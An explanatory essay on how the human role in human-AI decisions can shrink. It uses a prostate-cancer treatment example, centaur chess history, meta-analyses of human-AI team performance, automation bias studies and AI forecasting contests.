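# The future of the human role in human-AI collaboration

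## What is the human role in AI-assisted decisions, and what would count as its shrinking?

In human-AI collaboration, people and AI systems make decisions or do work together. For example, radiologists read scans with software that marks suspicious areas, and programmers hand whole tasks to AI agents, which use tools to carry out many steps with little supervision. The human role is what people do, decide or are owed in this process. That role may shrink as the systems improve. Whether it is already shrinking depends a good deal on which of its parts one measures, because an AI system can take over one part without affecting the others.

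In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital has to choose a treatment for a seventy-year-old man with early prostate cancer. He can have surgery, have radiotherapy, or leave the tumour untreated and return for regular tests. An AI system with access to his records estimates the outcome of each option and recommends one.

People can play six parts in a decision about how to treat a man's tumour. The first is supplying information, which includes the biopsy result but also something he told only a nurse, that he looks after his wife and cannot spend weeks recovering. The second is judging the facts, such as how aggressive the tumour is and how likely surgery is to leave him incontinent. The third is choosing among the options. The fourth is setting the aims, which in this case means saying how much risk of an earlier death he would accept to avoid the side effects. The fifth is approving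 the plan before anyone acts on it. The sixth is answering for the result, which means explaining it to the family and facing the complaint if it goes badly.

One person rarely performs all six parts. The patient sets the aims and consents, the specialists judge the facts, and the hospital is accountable for much of what follows. Setting the aims also differs in kind from judging the facts, because records of past patients can show that an estimate of incontinence risk was wrong, but not that this man minds incontinence too much. The steering role consists of setting an AI system's goals, values and limits without doing the work. Some people liken it to the way the limbic system directs the cortex. It is a leading candidate for the residual role, the part that would remain for people once AI outperforms them at the task.

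### Dividing the work between people and machines

Engineers were dividing tasks between people and machines long before software could recommend a cancer treatment. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that included eleven statements about what people or machines do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them. Fitts and his nine co-authors credited people with six advantages: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what matters, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They credited machines with five: responding quickly and with force, doing routine repetitive tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation),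 and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list is a design rule under which engineers automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

Under that rule, the human role shrinks whenever engineers build a machine that removes another item from the human column, and they have removed several. Long-term storage is an obvious one, and de Winter and Dodou noted in 2011 that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers. The 1951 report partly anticipated this, warning that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build. By 1962 Fitts himself was calling the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had also noticed a deeper problem. If psychologists understood how a person performs a function well enough to model it mathematically, engineers could presumably build a machine that performed it as well or better. The human column would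 then list only what psychologists had not yet worked out.

De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough theory of what gets automated. They argue that performance is the main driving force, and that a function goes to the machine when the machine does it better than the person. That seems fair, but the list covers only abilities and leaves out preferring one outcome to another and answering to the family.

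It also treats the two columns as if one could add them up. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, objected that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A doctor who reviews recommendations all day has a different job from one who works out treatments, and she may be worse at it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, similarly criticize lawmakers who assume that a person plus a machine will have the strengths of both. They want regulators to look at the whole system, including the person, instead of just adding a human to it.

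Another tradition defines the human role by how much control the person has over decisions and actions. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. A few levels up, the computer narrows the options and suggests one. Around the middle, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and one level higher it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At the top, the computer decides whether to act at all and whether to tell anyone. Parasuraman and colleagues later split the job into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can be automated to a different level. The cancer clinic, for example, might automate nearly all of the analysis but leave the decisions to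 people.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a shorter scale for AI agents, based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A weak agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. If this is right, better AI does not by itself reduce anyone's authority. Someone has to hand that authority over, though there may be strong pressure to do so.

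Authority can also be divided into parts. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes the authority to carry out a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start it, and to change the terms of the collaboration. The same distinction applies in a hospital, where a doctor may approve every treatment plan while software decides which patients' cases come up for review, and when. Her signature on a plan does not show that software made those decisions.

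### Four measures of shrinking

One can measure the human role by the share of the work people do, their marginal contribution to the quality of the result, their authority over the outcome, or the number of people the process needs. Hours and jobs are fairly easy to count, and one can at least look for authority in the rules and the software's settings, but marginal contribution takes more care to measure.

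It is how much worse the outcome would be if the human were removed. Write L<sub>H</sub> for the rate of error of the doctor alone, L<sub>AI</sub> for that of the AI system alone, and L<sub>HAI</sub> for that of the two together. The doctor's marginal contribution is then L<sub>AI</sub> − L<sub>HAI</sub>. Complementarity is the case in which the pair does better than either alone, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the standard definition:

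L<sub>HAI</sub> < min(L<sub>H</sub>, L<sub>AI</sub>)

Suppose a doctor alone would choose the wrong treatment for 15 patients in 100, and an AI system alone for 10. If the two together get 7 wrong, they do better than either would alone, which is called complementarity, and the doctor's contribution is 3 fewer errors per 100 patients. If together they get 12 wrong, the AI system has helped the doctor, but her contribution is minus 2 because the hospital would have 2 fewer errors using the AI system alone. When the AI system is more accurate than the doctor, complementarity and a positive human contribution are the same condition, which is why so much of the argument over the human role is about complementarity.

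The definition has gaps, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. It gives only a yes or no, regardless of how large the gain was or how much time and attention it took. Two poor partners can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Applying it also requires the right answers, which are known only afterwards. For a choice of treatment they may never be known, because nobody sees how the man would have fared on the treatment he did not get, so researchers have to compare groups of patients instead. Counting errors also requires a standard of "wrong". If he would rather live with a tumour than with incontinence, the plan that maximises his years of life is the wrong plan for him. An error count takes that standard as given, so it leaves out the contribution of the person who supplied it.

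Some researchers measure the person's influence directly. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory. Let Y be the machine's classification of a case and X the action that the person then selects. Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty in a variable, and the human share of responsibility is

H(X | Y) / H(X)

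This is the fraction of the uncertainty about the person's action that remains after one knows the machine's output. It is zero if she always does what the machine indicates, and one if the output gives no clue to what she will do.

Douer and Meyer analysed a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or noise, with a human who decides whether to fire. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at this classification, the human's share of influence over the decision falls below 20 per cent. Above three times, it is close to nothing. The calculation assumes a perfectly rational person who knows exactly how good the machine is, so the share for real operators could be higher or lower. A large share also doesn't mean that the human improves the decision. A doctor who overruled an AI system on a coin toss would have a large share and would do harm. *Explaining and Improving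 Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) comes closer to measuring benefit, because its framework puts a value on the information that a human's decisions add to the AI's.

In the hospital example, the four measures can give different results. Suppose a doctor must sign every treatment plan and always does. She can refuse any plan, so her authority is complete. But patients get exactly the treatments they would have got without her, so her contribution to accuracy and her share on Douer and Meyer's formula are both zero. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of jobs like hers, which gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

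The doctor is also still responsible for the result. Douer and Meyer borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system she could hardly have controlled fails, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of the same kind of scapegoating under UK and EU legal frameworks. People seem to notice when they matter less. In the experiments of *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), participants' sense of responsibility rose and fell with the share the paper's model gave them. The law may therefore still hold the doctor responsible after she has stopped feeling that she is.

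Other combinations are possible. The nurse who passes on one remark about the patient's wife does almost none of the work but may change the whole plan. A consultant who spends an hour reworking each recommendation does a lot of work, but his contribution is negative if his changes make the recommendations worse on average. If one doctor can sign for the patients whom ten used to see, the hospital needs nine fewer doctors for them, although the authority attached to each decision has not changed. If a hospital let the AI system choose alone based on the doctors' notes, the doctors would contribute a lot but decide nothing. So a claim that the human role is shrinking or holding up means little unless we know which measure it is based on.

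### Four grounds for keeping a person

A person might stay in the decision because she improves the result, because she supplies the aims, because she guards against a faulty system, or because she has a right to decide. Crootof and colleagues give a longer list of roles, in which the corrective role roughly corresponds to improving the result, the resilience role to guarding against a faulty system, and the dignitary role to having a right to decide. These reasons fail under different conditions, so each needs its own test.

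Of the reasons for keeping a person in a decision, improving the result is the one that better AI threatens most directly. She can improve the result only while she has or notices information that the AI system lacks, and can tell when to act on it. She no longer does so once the system has all her information and uses it at least as well, or once she overrules it in the wrong cases. A trial that compares results with and without her can settle whether she improves them, for that task and that system.

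People can supply the aims of a decision even when they are less accurate than the machine. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, a person working with a machine three times as good at telling targets from noise has a share of under 10 per cent when the two weigh the possible mistakes similarly. Her share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent when their preferences differ sharply, because a rational person will not follow advice that serves somebody else's priorities, however well informed it is. If the machine is given her preferences, her share falls again. This reason for a human role would therefore no longer hold if an AI system could learn what people want well enough that asking them added nothing. Measurements of diagnostic accuracy cannot show whether a system can do that.

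Oversight means watching and checking a system in case it is faulty, and being able to correct or stop it. It can justify keeping a person who adds nothing in a normal year, but only if she can recognise a fault when it comes and has the time and power to act. The 1951 report urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down, and it predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill at flying by hand. The doctor who signs every plan may be reading each one closely and finding nothing wrong, or she may not be reading them. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, so the hospital would have to slip some bad plans into a simulated caseload and count how many she caught.

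A person's right to decide does not depend on how well they decide. The man with the tumour may refuse a treatment that would help him, and a more accurate prediction of the benefit does not weaken his refusal. Some legal duties to keep a person involved rest partly on this right. It belongs to the patient, and in public matters perhaps to citizens, but a radiologist has no comparable right to keep reading scans. The right has no practical value if its holder is given a form to sign but no real alternative. The patient can also hand the decision to his doctor or to the software, keeping only the power to take it back. If most patients did that, they would still have the right, but people would be doing very little of the deciding.

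## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

Chess is the best-documented case of people and computers working in teams. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a match he played the following year against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. They played what Kasparov called "advanced chess", in which each player used a PC running a chess program of his choice. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov attributed the change to the computers calculating tactics for both players, which he had previously done better than Topalov.

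In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several groups of grandmasters, players with the highest title in chess, entered with several computers each. According to Kasparov, the mixed teams dominated even the strongest computers, including Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. But the winning team, ZackS, was two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov credited their skill in getting the computers to look very deeply into particular positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat either a strong computer alone or a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

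That is a lot to conclude from one tournament, but later ones support some of it. In *Freestyle* (2008), Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in these events and reported on them, listed the first seven champions. The winning side included a grandmaster or international master (the next title down) in only three of the seven tournaments. All seven winners had advanced knowledge of engines (chess programs) and good opening books (files of prepared opening moves). They also all had strong hardware, so we cannot tell from the list how much of their success came from process and how much from computing power. Better evidence comes from a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, which compared the same players' results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between the two.

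Players' accounts give some idea of the process. Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician and club player, won the fifth tournament in March 2007. He explained in Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* (2007) that he ran the same engine on two computers. One searched for the best line as deeply as it could, while the other showed him two to four alternatives so he could see whether a move was forced. He thought the important skill was knowing which positions the engine tended to misjudge and correcting for those errors. He had also spent months studying openings he expected his opponents to play.

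### How the human contribution faded

Unaided engines were already close behind the teams by then. In June 2007, a 32-processor computer playing without human help came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It came only sixth in the final, which a team of people with computers won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Two entrants had qualified for the previous final with an engine playing automatically, then switched to mixed human-computer play for the final itself. According to Nickel, they expected their opponents to have prepared special lines against an unattended engine. Human judgement therefore still helped, partly because a machine that always plays the same way is easier to prepare for.

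From the seventh tournament on, the organisers banned automatic play and required people to enter every move by hand. This ended the cleanest available comparison between teams and engines alone. Late in 2007 Viswanathan Anand, the new world champion, drew two games of advanced chess with his predecessor, Vladimir Kramnik. Nickel reports Anand saying that at rapid speeds it was quite difficult to find better moves than the computer's.

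For later years, the best evidence comes from correspondence chess. Players can take days or weeks over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Hans Berliner won its fifth world championship, long before useful engines existed, with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, completed in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Leaving such cases aside, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary decisive game among the remaining 120.

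The next final had 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins came from the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten players now share the title, according to the federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). By August 2026, 54 per cent of the games in the final after that had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!", according to the following year's report (Tani, 2026).

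Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, explains that he used to win by looking for new moves in known openings. Engines undervalued these moves because the benefits lay beyond the depth they searched. In one game, a published opening guide recommended castling, and so did engines of the time, because it won a pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw because Black could block the position, so he moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win. He was still winning this way in 2017, with a move he describes as inspired by a human and confirmed by a computer.

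Edwards blames the change on engines that use neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions instead of relying on rules that programmers write. He thinks the main hope left for people may be slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, where a plan can take more moves to work than an engine can calculate ahead. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. He needed 37 moves to get Osipov to advance one pawn to the square he wanted. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty. He had to change plans, and the game was drawn.

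By most measures, correspondence players have kept their role, but one player's contribution now has almost no visible effect on the result. Players have complete authority over their moves and can put in a great deal of work. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying and failing to win a single game, The Spectator reports. People also still enter: 221 players started the preliminary round of the world championship in 2026, up from 180 the year before, although the federation has struggled to find 17 qualified players willing to play a final.

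### Did people become a hindrance?

The correspondence results do not support the common claim that a human partner now makes an engine play worse. If players often replaced good engine moves with bad ones, their opponents, who have similar engines, would be winning games. The players may be adding nothing, or they may be improving moves in positions that would have been drawn anyway. Both possibilities are consistent with a draw rate close to 100 per cent.

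A fair test would pit an engine alone against the same engine with a human partner, with the same hardware and thinking time. It would also need unbalanced starting positions, which the main engine tournament uses to avoid too many draws. Neither the correspondence finals nor the later freestyle events made this comparison. They do show that human partners sometimes do harm by entering the wrong move, as Edwards's opponent did. Nickel reports that a mouse slip decided a game in the fifth freestyle final.

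If a human partner does have something to offer, the team still has to decide when to follow the human's advice. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied this problem with simulated teams ("centaur" is the usual name for a human-computer team in chess). The human was replaced by Maia, a neural network trained on human games to play as people do, at the level of a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, an engine trained only by playing against itself. When the two chose the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" picked one of the two moves.

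The teams played 1,000 games against Stockfish, another engine. Their score was the number of wins plus half the number of draws, divided by the number of games. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and Shoresh and Loewenstein tried several managers:

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with a strong engine as manager | 0.48–0.50 |
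| Team, with a trained network as manager | 0.54 |
| Team, with an "oracle" as manager | 0.80 |

The oracle played out the game after each of the two moves, using the opponent's actual program, and picked the move that led to the better result. No manager could do this in a real game. The strong engine acted as an expert, rating the two moves by its own standards. It achieved only about a quarter of the oracle's gain, even though it would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent if it had chosen its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the engine was too strong for this role, because it rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela had to play it.

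The trained network did better with less knowledge of chess. It received the position but not the two suggested moves, and it learned from the results of earlier games which partner to trust in each kind of position. This fits Nielsen's view that a good centaur knows an engine's weaknesses, and Kasparov's view that playing strength is not what matters most. But the network did learn some chess, such as paying more attention to pieces under attack, so a manager who knew nothing about the game would probably fail.

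When Shoresh and Loewenstein paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela, the gains shrank. Both the expert and the trained network still improved on Leela alone when Leela was moderately stronger, but neither did in the more unequal teams. The oracle still found a considerable gain, though it rarely chose the weaker player's move. Maia therefore still had valuable moves in a few positions, but neither the expert nor the network could tell which ones.

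No people took part in these experiments. Maia stood in for a human player and the expert was an engine, so the results don't show how well a grandmaster would have chosen. The oracle's score also overstates the value of human judgement, because some of the gain comes from having two moves to choose from and knowing how the opponent will reply. An oracle choosing between two different engines might gain too.

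### How far does chess generalise?

Some people have drawn a hopeful general lesson from the 2005 tournament. In *How To Become A Centaur*, Case (2018) argued that mixed teams beat computers because people and machines are good at different things, and took hope from the "no free lunch" theorem that people would keep some advantages. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. But people face only some of those problems, so the theorem is compatible with machines being better at chess and at every other task that anyone cares about.

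Chess also makes it unusually hard for a person to stay useful, because both players can see the whole board and a human partner knows nothing about the position that the engine does not. A nurse may know something an AI does not, such as that a patient looks after his wife, if nobody has recorded it. Even in chess, some of the last human advantages came from knowing things that were not on the board. Edwards chose his opening against Osipov partly because Osipov had previously played it inaccurately. But hidden information is not enough by itself to keep people useful. Kasparov pointed out in 2010 that computers were already getting better at poker, where neither side can see the other's cards.

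The rules of chess also define success, so an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. Chess has no equivalent of the prostate patient who would accept a greater risk of dying to avoid incontinence. It therefore tests whether a person can improve the result, but provides very little evidence about whether people are still needed to choose the aims.

People choose the aims of chess when they write its rules. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by 2025 about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments were ending in draws. Nickel organised a tournament to test a scoring system that splits the four points for a drawn game 3–1 if one side has more material at the end, and 2–2 otherwise. Readers disagreed about whether this would improve chess, and one feared that players would stop sacrificing pieces. Playing strength does not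 settle their disagreement, which is about what kind of game people want.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects software engineering to follow the same course as chess. On a podcast in 2026, he said that software was already in its "centaur phase" and that demand for engineers might even rise during it, but that "the period may be very brief" (Briefly, *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*). He said that 15 to 20 years ago, a person checking a computer's chess moves could beat either a person or a computer alone. Briefly also reports him saying that AI can now beat people without a human supervisor, which is true but does not show that supervisors are useless. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports him saying that machines have entirely surpassed the mixed teams, which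 tournament results do not establish.

The chess record also gives little reason to expect the period to be very brief. A human-led team was still finishing ahead of a 32-processor machine ten years after Deep Blue's victory, and Edwards was winning with his own ideas ten years after that. Software could move faster, but that would have to come from the pace of AI progress in programming. The comparison with chess works best for the parts of programming that a computer can score, such as whether a program passes its tests. A customer who orders a booking system may not know what she wants until she has used one, so a program can pass every test and still not meet her needs.

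## Do people improve the decisions of today's AI systems?

Researchers in fields other than chess have often compared an AI system alone with the same system and a human partner, though chess itself never produced a clean comparison of this kind. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Many of the experiments tested several versions of a task, so there were 370 comparisons in all.

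The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as accuracy or rated quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M<sub>HAI</sub> − M<sub>B</sub>) / SD

M<sub>HAI</sub> is the average score of the human-AI team, and M<sub>B</sub> is the average score of the baseline. SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. J is a correction factor slightly below one that keeps small samples from exaggerating the difference. If people got 70 per cent right alone and 75 per cent with AI, and the standard deviation was 10 points, g would be about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

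| Team compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI clearly helped people, although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies reporting such help, so their estimate of 0.64 may be too high. But on average, the measured scores would have been higher if the stronger partner, human or AI, had worked alone.

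The comparison with AI alone measures how much people add. Its average of 0.30 combines gains and losses. Adding people raised the score a great deal where they were better than the AI, but lowered it by about half a standard deviation where the AI was better, as it was in 249 of the 370 comparisons. If the same pattern holds for a single task over time, people will stop improving the result around when the AI overtakes them. The meta-analysis cannot confirm this, because it compares different tasks and doesn't track any of them as the AI improves.

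The average is also weak evidence about current systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the experiments came before today's leading language models, and many used simple programs that sort cases into categories. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or office. Teams also did better in the later experiments. In those from 2020, they fell short of the better partner by 0.56 on average, while in those from 2022 and 2023 they roughly matched it.

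Only 34 of the comparisons involved creating something, such as a text or an image. In these, the teams beat the better partner by 0.19, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. In the others, people chose between options or estimated a number, and the teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines insight, which people can supply, with routine filling in of details, which AI does well. This explanation is plausible, and it matters more now that so many people use AI to write.

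### Rejecting right advice and following wrong advice

In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its output first and a person made the final decision. If the task has a right answer, this person can change the team's accuracy only by correcting the AI's mistakes or by overruling it when it is right. Their contribution is the number of mistakes they correct minus the number they introduce. If an AI system chooses the wrong treatment for 10 patients in 100, a doctor who corrects four of those choices but changes one right choice to a wrong one reduces the errors to seven. If she corrects four but changes six right choices to wrong ones, the errors rise to 12.

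When people follow wrong advice from an AI, they miss a chance to correct it, but the team does no worse than the AI alone, which would have made the same mistake. Too much trust therefore can't explain why teams did worse than a stronger AI. On tasks with right answers, a team does worse than the AI alone only when people reject right advice more often than they correct wrong advice.

In one set of experiments, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), people improved an AI system's decisions on one task and made them worse on another. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer, and in some cases a description of how accurate it was on that type of example, before giving their own. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. In identifying birds, people alone got 81 per cent right and people with the AI got 90 per cent, so they must have corrected at least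 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent right and people with the AI got 69 per cent, so they introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This may often be true, but the two abilities are different. In the chess simulations, a very strong engine was mediocre at choosing which partner's move to play.

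Doctors also fail to make full use of good advice. Margondai and colleagues summarise an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which giving radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also mistakenly treated them as independent of their own judgement. When a doctor and a program both react to the same shadow on an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

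Goh and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, helped doctors with diagnosis. According to Margondai and colleagues, doctors who could consult it had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for doctors who could not, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so on these figures adding a doctor lowered the score by 16 points. The scores do not show whether the doctors rejected good suggestions or never asked the questions that would have produced them. Those problems need different remedies, since a doctor who asks poor questions will not do better just by trusting the answers more.

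The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with assessments that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them wrong. Margondai and colleagues report that the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when the assessment was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the more experienced radiologists, but the drop was still large.

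Since the researchers planted the wrong suggestions, the experiment does not show how often radiologists are misled in practice. A good system might rarely mislead them. But the result weakens the case for keeping a radiologist mainly to catch the system's errors, because radiologists are most likely to make mistakes when the system's suggestion is wrong.

People may become less careful when the AI they work with is better. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), recruiters who had a higher-quality AI system read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose system was deliberately imperfect. Separately, monitoring can reduce attention and skill over longer periods.

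Telling people to trust the AI more would lead them to reject less of its correct advice but follow more of its wrong advice. They need to learn when to trust it, and the usual aids have not reliably taught them this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's output nor displaying its confidence significantly affected how teams performed.

### Forecasting

Forecasting contests are a useful test of current AI because nobody knows the answers when the contestants make their predictions, so the AI cannot have learned them in training. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting site Metaculus runs the contest each season. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that, in a field of hundreds, AI systems also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth.

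Other comparisons are closer. Metaculus also runs a tournament for AI forecasters, or bots, and in early 2026 it compared a team of the best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. The bots finished 1.25 points behind on Metaculus's scoring rule, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead, so neither side was clearly better. The bots had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot when forecasters were scored individually.

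In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and updated their predictions very little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but its objection is reasonable. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

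These contests pit people against AI, so they cannot show what a person would add to an AI forecaster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the "human" results may come from people and AI working together.

People also design the bots. Metaculus enters its own bots, which use standard language models with a shared prompt. Until 2026, at least one of them had always finished in the top ten, but in the spring 2026 tournament outside developers' bots took all ten places. The winner ran several research processes in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. The outside developers' bots may have done better because of their design, or because they used better models or more computing power.

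A few studies have looked at people forecasting with AI. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters one of two AI assistants, one designed to give good advice and the other to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events had happened. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that even the overconfident assistant made people more accurate, though the experiment does not show why. People may have ignored the bad numbers and used the arguments, or thought for longer. The result is about what AI adds to people's forecasts, so it does not show whether people improve the AI's.

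*AIA Forecaster* (2025) provides better evidence that people can add something. It describes an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus of a prediction market, where traders bet on events. Combining the two gave better forecasts than either alone, so both the traders and the system contributed something. This fits the meta-analysis, where teams gained when people were the stronger partner. But this result came before AI forecasters caught up with the best people.

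*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, tested a case in which AI was well ahead. The researchers asked language models which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. They gave the same task to 346 managers, and three trained investors ranked all the projects. The researchers compared each ranking with the amounts raised, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for one unrelated to the result. The best model scored 0.74 and the best investor 0.45. Combining their rankings gave 0.67, better than the investor but worse than the model, and no other pairing of a person with a model showed a gain from working together.

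With only 30 projects, these figures are uncertain, and even the gap between the best model and the best investor could just about be due to chance. The combined ranking also gave the investor's ranking as much weight as the model's. Giving the investor's less weight might have done less harm or even helped, depending on how much the investor's errors differed from the model's.

People may have more to offer on conditional questions. A government wants to know how a policy would change the crime rate, not only what the rate will be. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions. Experts consulted for the post thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. These were only impressions, and the institute was still working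 on a proper test. If the experts are right, people may still be the stronger partner on the forecasts that matter most for decisions.

### What the experiments leave out

A common reply to these results is that the experiments remove most of what people could contribute. Csaszar and colleagues gave the managers and the models the same project descriptions, had them judge separately, and combined the answers. A real investor could phone the founder or ask a friend in the industry about the product. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that people and AI working together during the task might do better.

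Some studies restrict people much more. Margondai and colleagues describe a study by Nori and colleagues (2025) in which an AI system got 80 to 85.5 per cent of 304 published medical cases right, while 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. The cases were unusually hard, and the doctors were generalists who could not use a search engine or consult a colleague. We can infer very little from the study about how such doctors would do in a clinic, let alone with the system's help.

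The reply is right that the experiments mostly test whether people judge the facts better than AI when both have the same file. The nurse who knows that a patient looks after his wife could not have helped in such a test, because her knowledge is not in the file. Accuracy scores can also miss rare but very harmful errors. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth keeping if they prevent those errors, even when they make the average result worse.

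But none of this shows that people would improve the result if they had more information, because they would still have to use it in the right cases. The doctors in Goh's study had access to a better source of answers and gained almost nothing from it.

Changing the workflow has sometimes helped. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work between people and AI in advance. In one, by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave an AI system feedback on particular features. The AI then made the assessment and was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent without the therapists' feedback and 75 per cent for the therapists alone.

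Hemmer and colleagues (2023) built a model that classified images and estimated how a person would classify them. For each image, it compared its own confidence with the person's predicted confidence, and gave the person the images where theirs was higher. Together, the model and the people got 84 per cent right, compared with 75 per cent for the model alone and 67 per cent for people alone.

In both experiments, people improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI, contrary to the usual pattern. They also could not overrule it. Lee's therapists gave the AI their observations and left the assessment to it, and Hemmer's participants classified only the images that the model sent them. So people contributed more by having less authority than in the usual arrangement, where the AI advises and a person decides.

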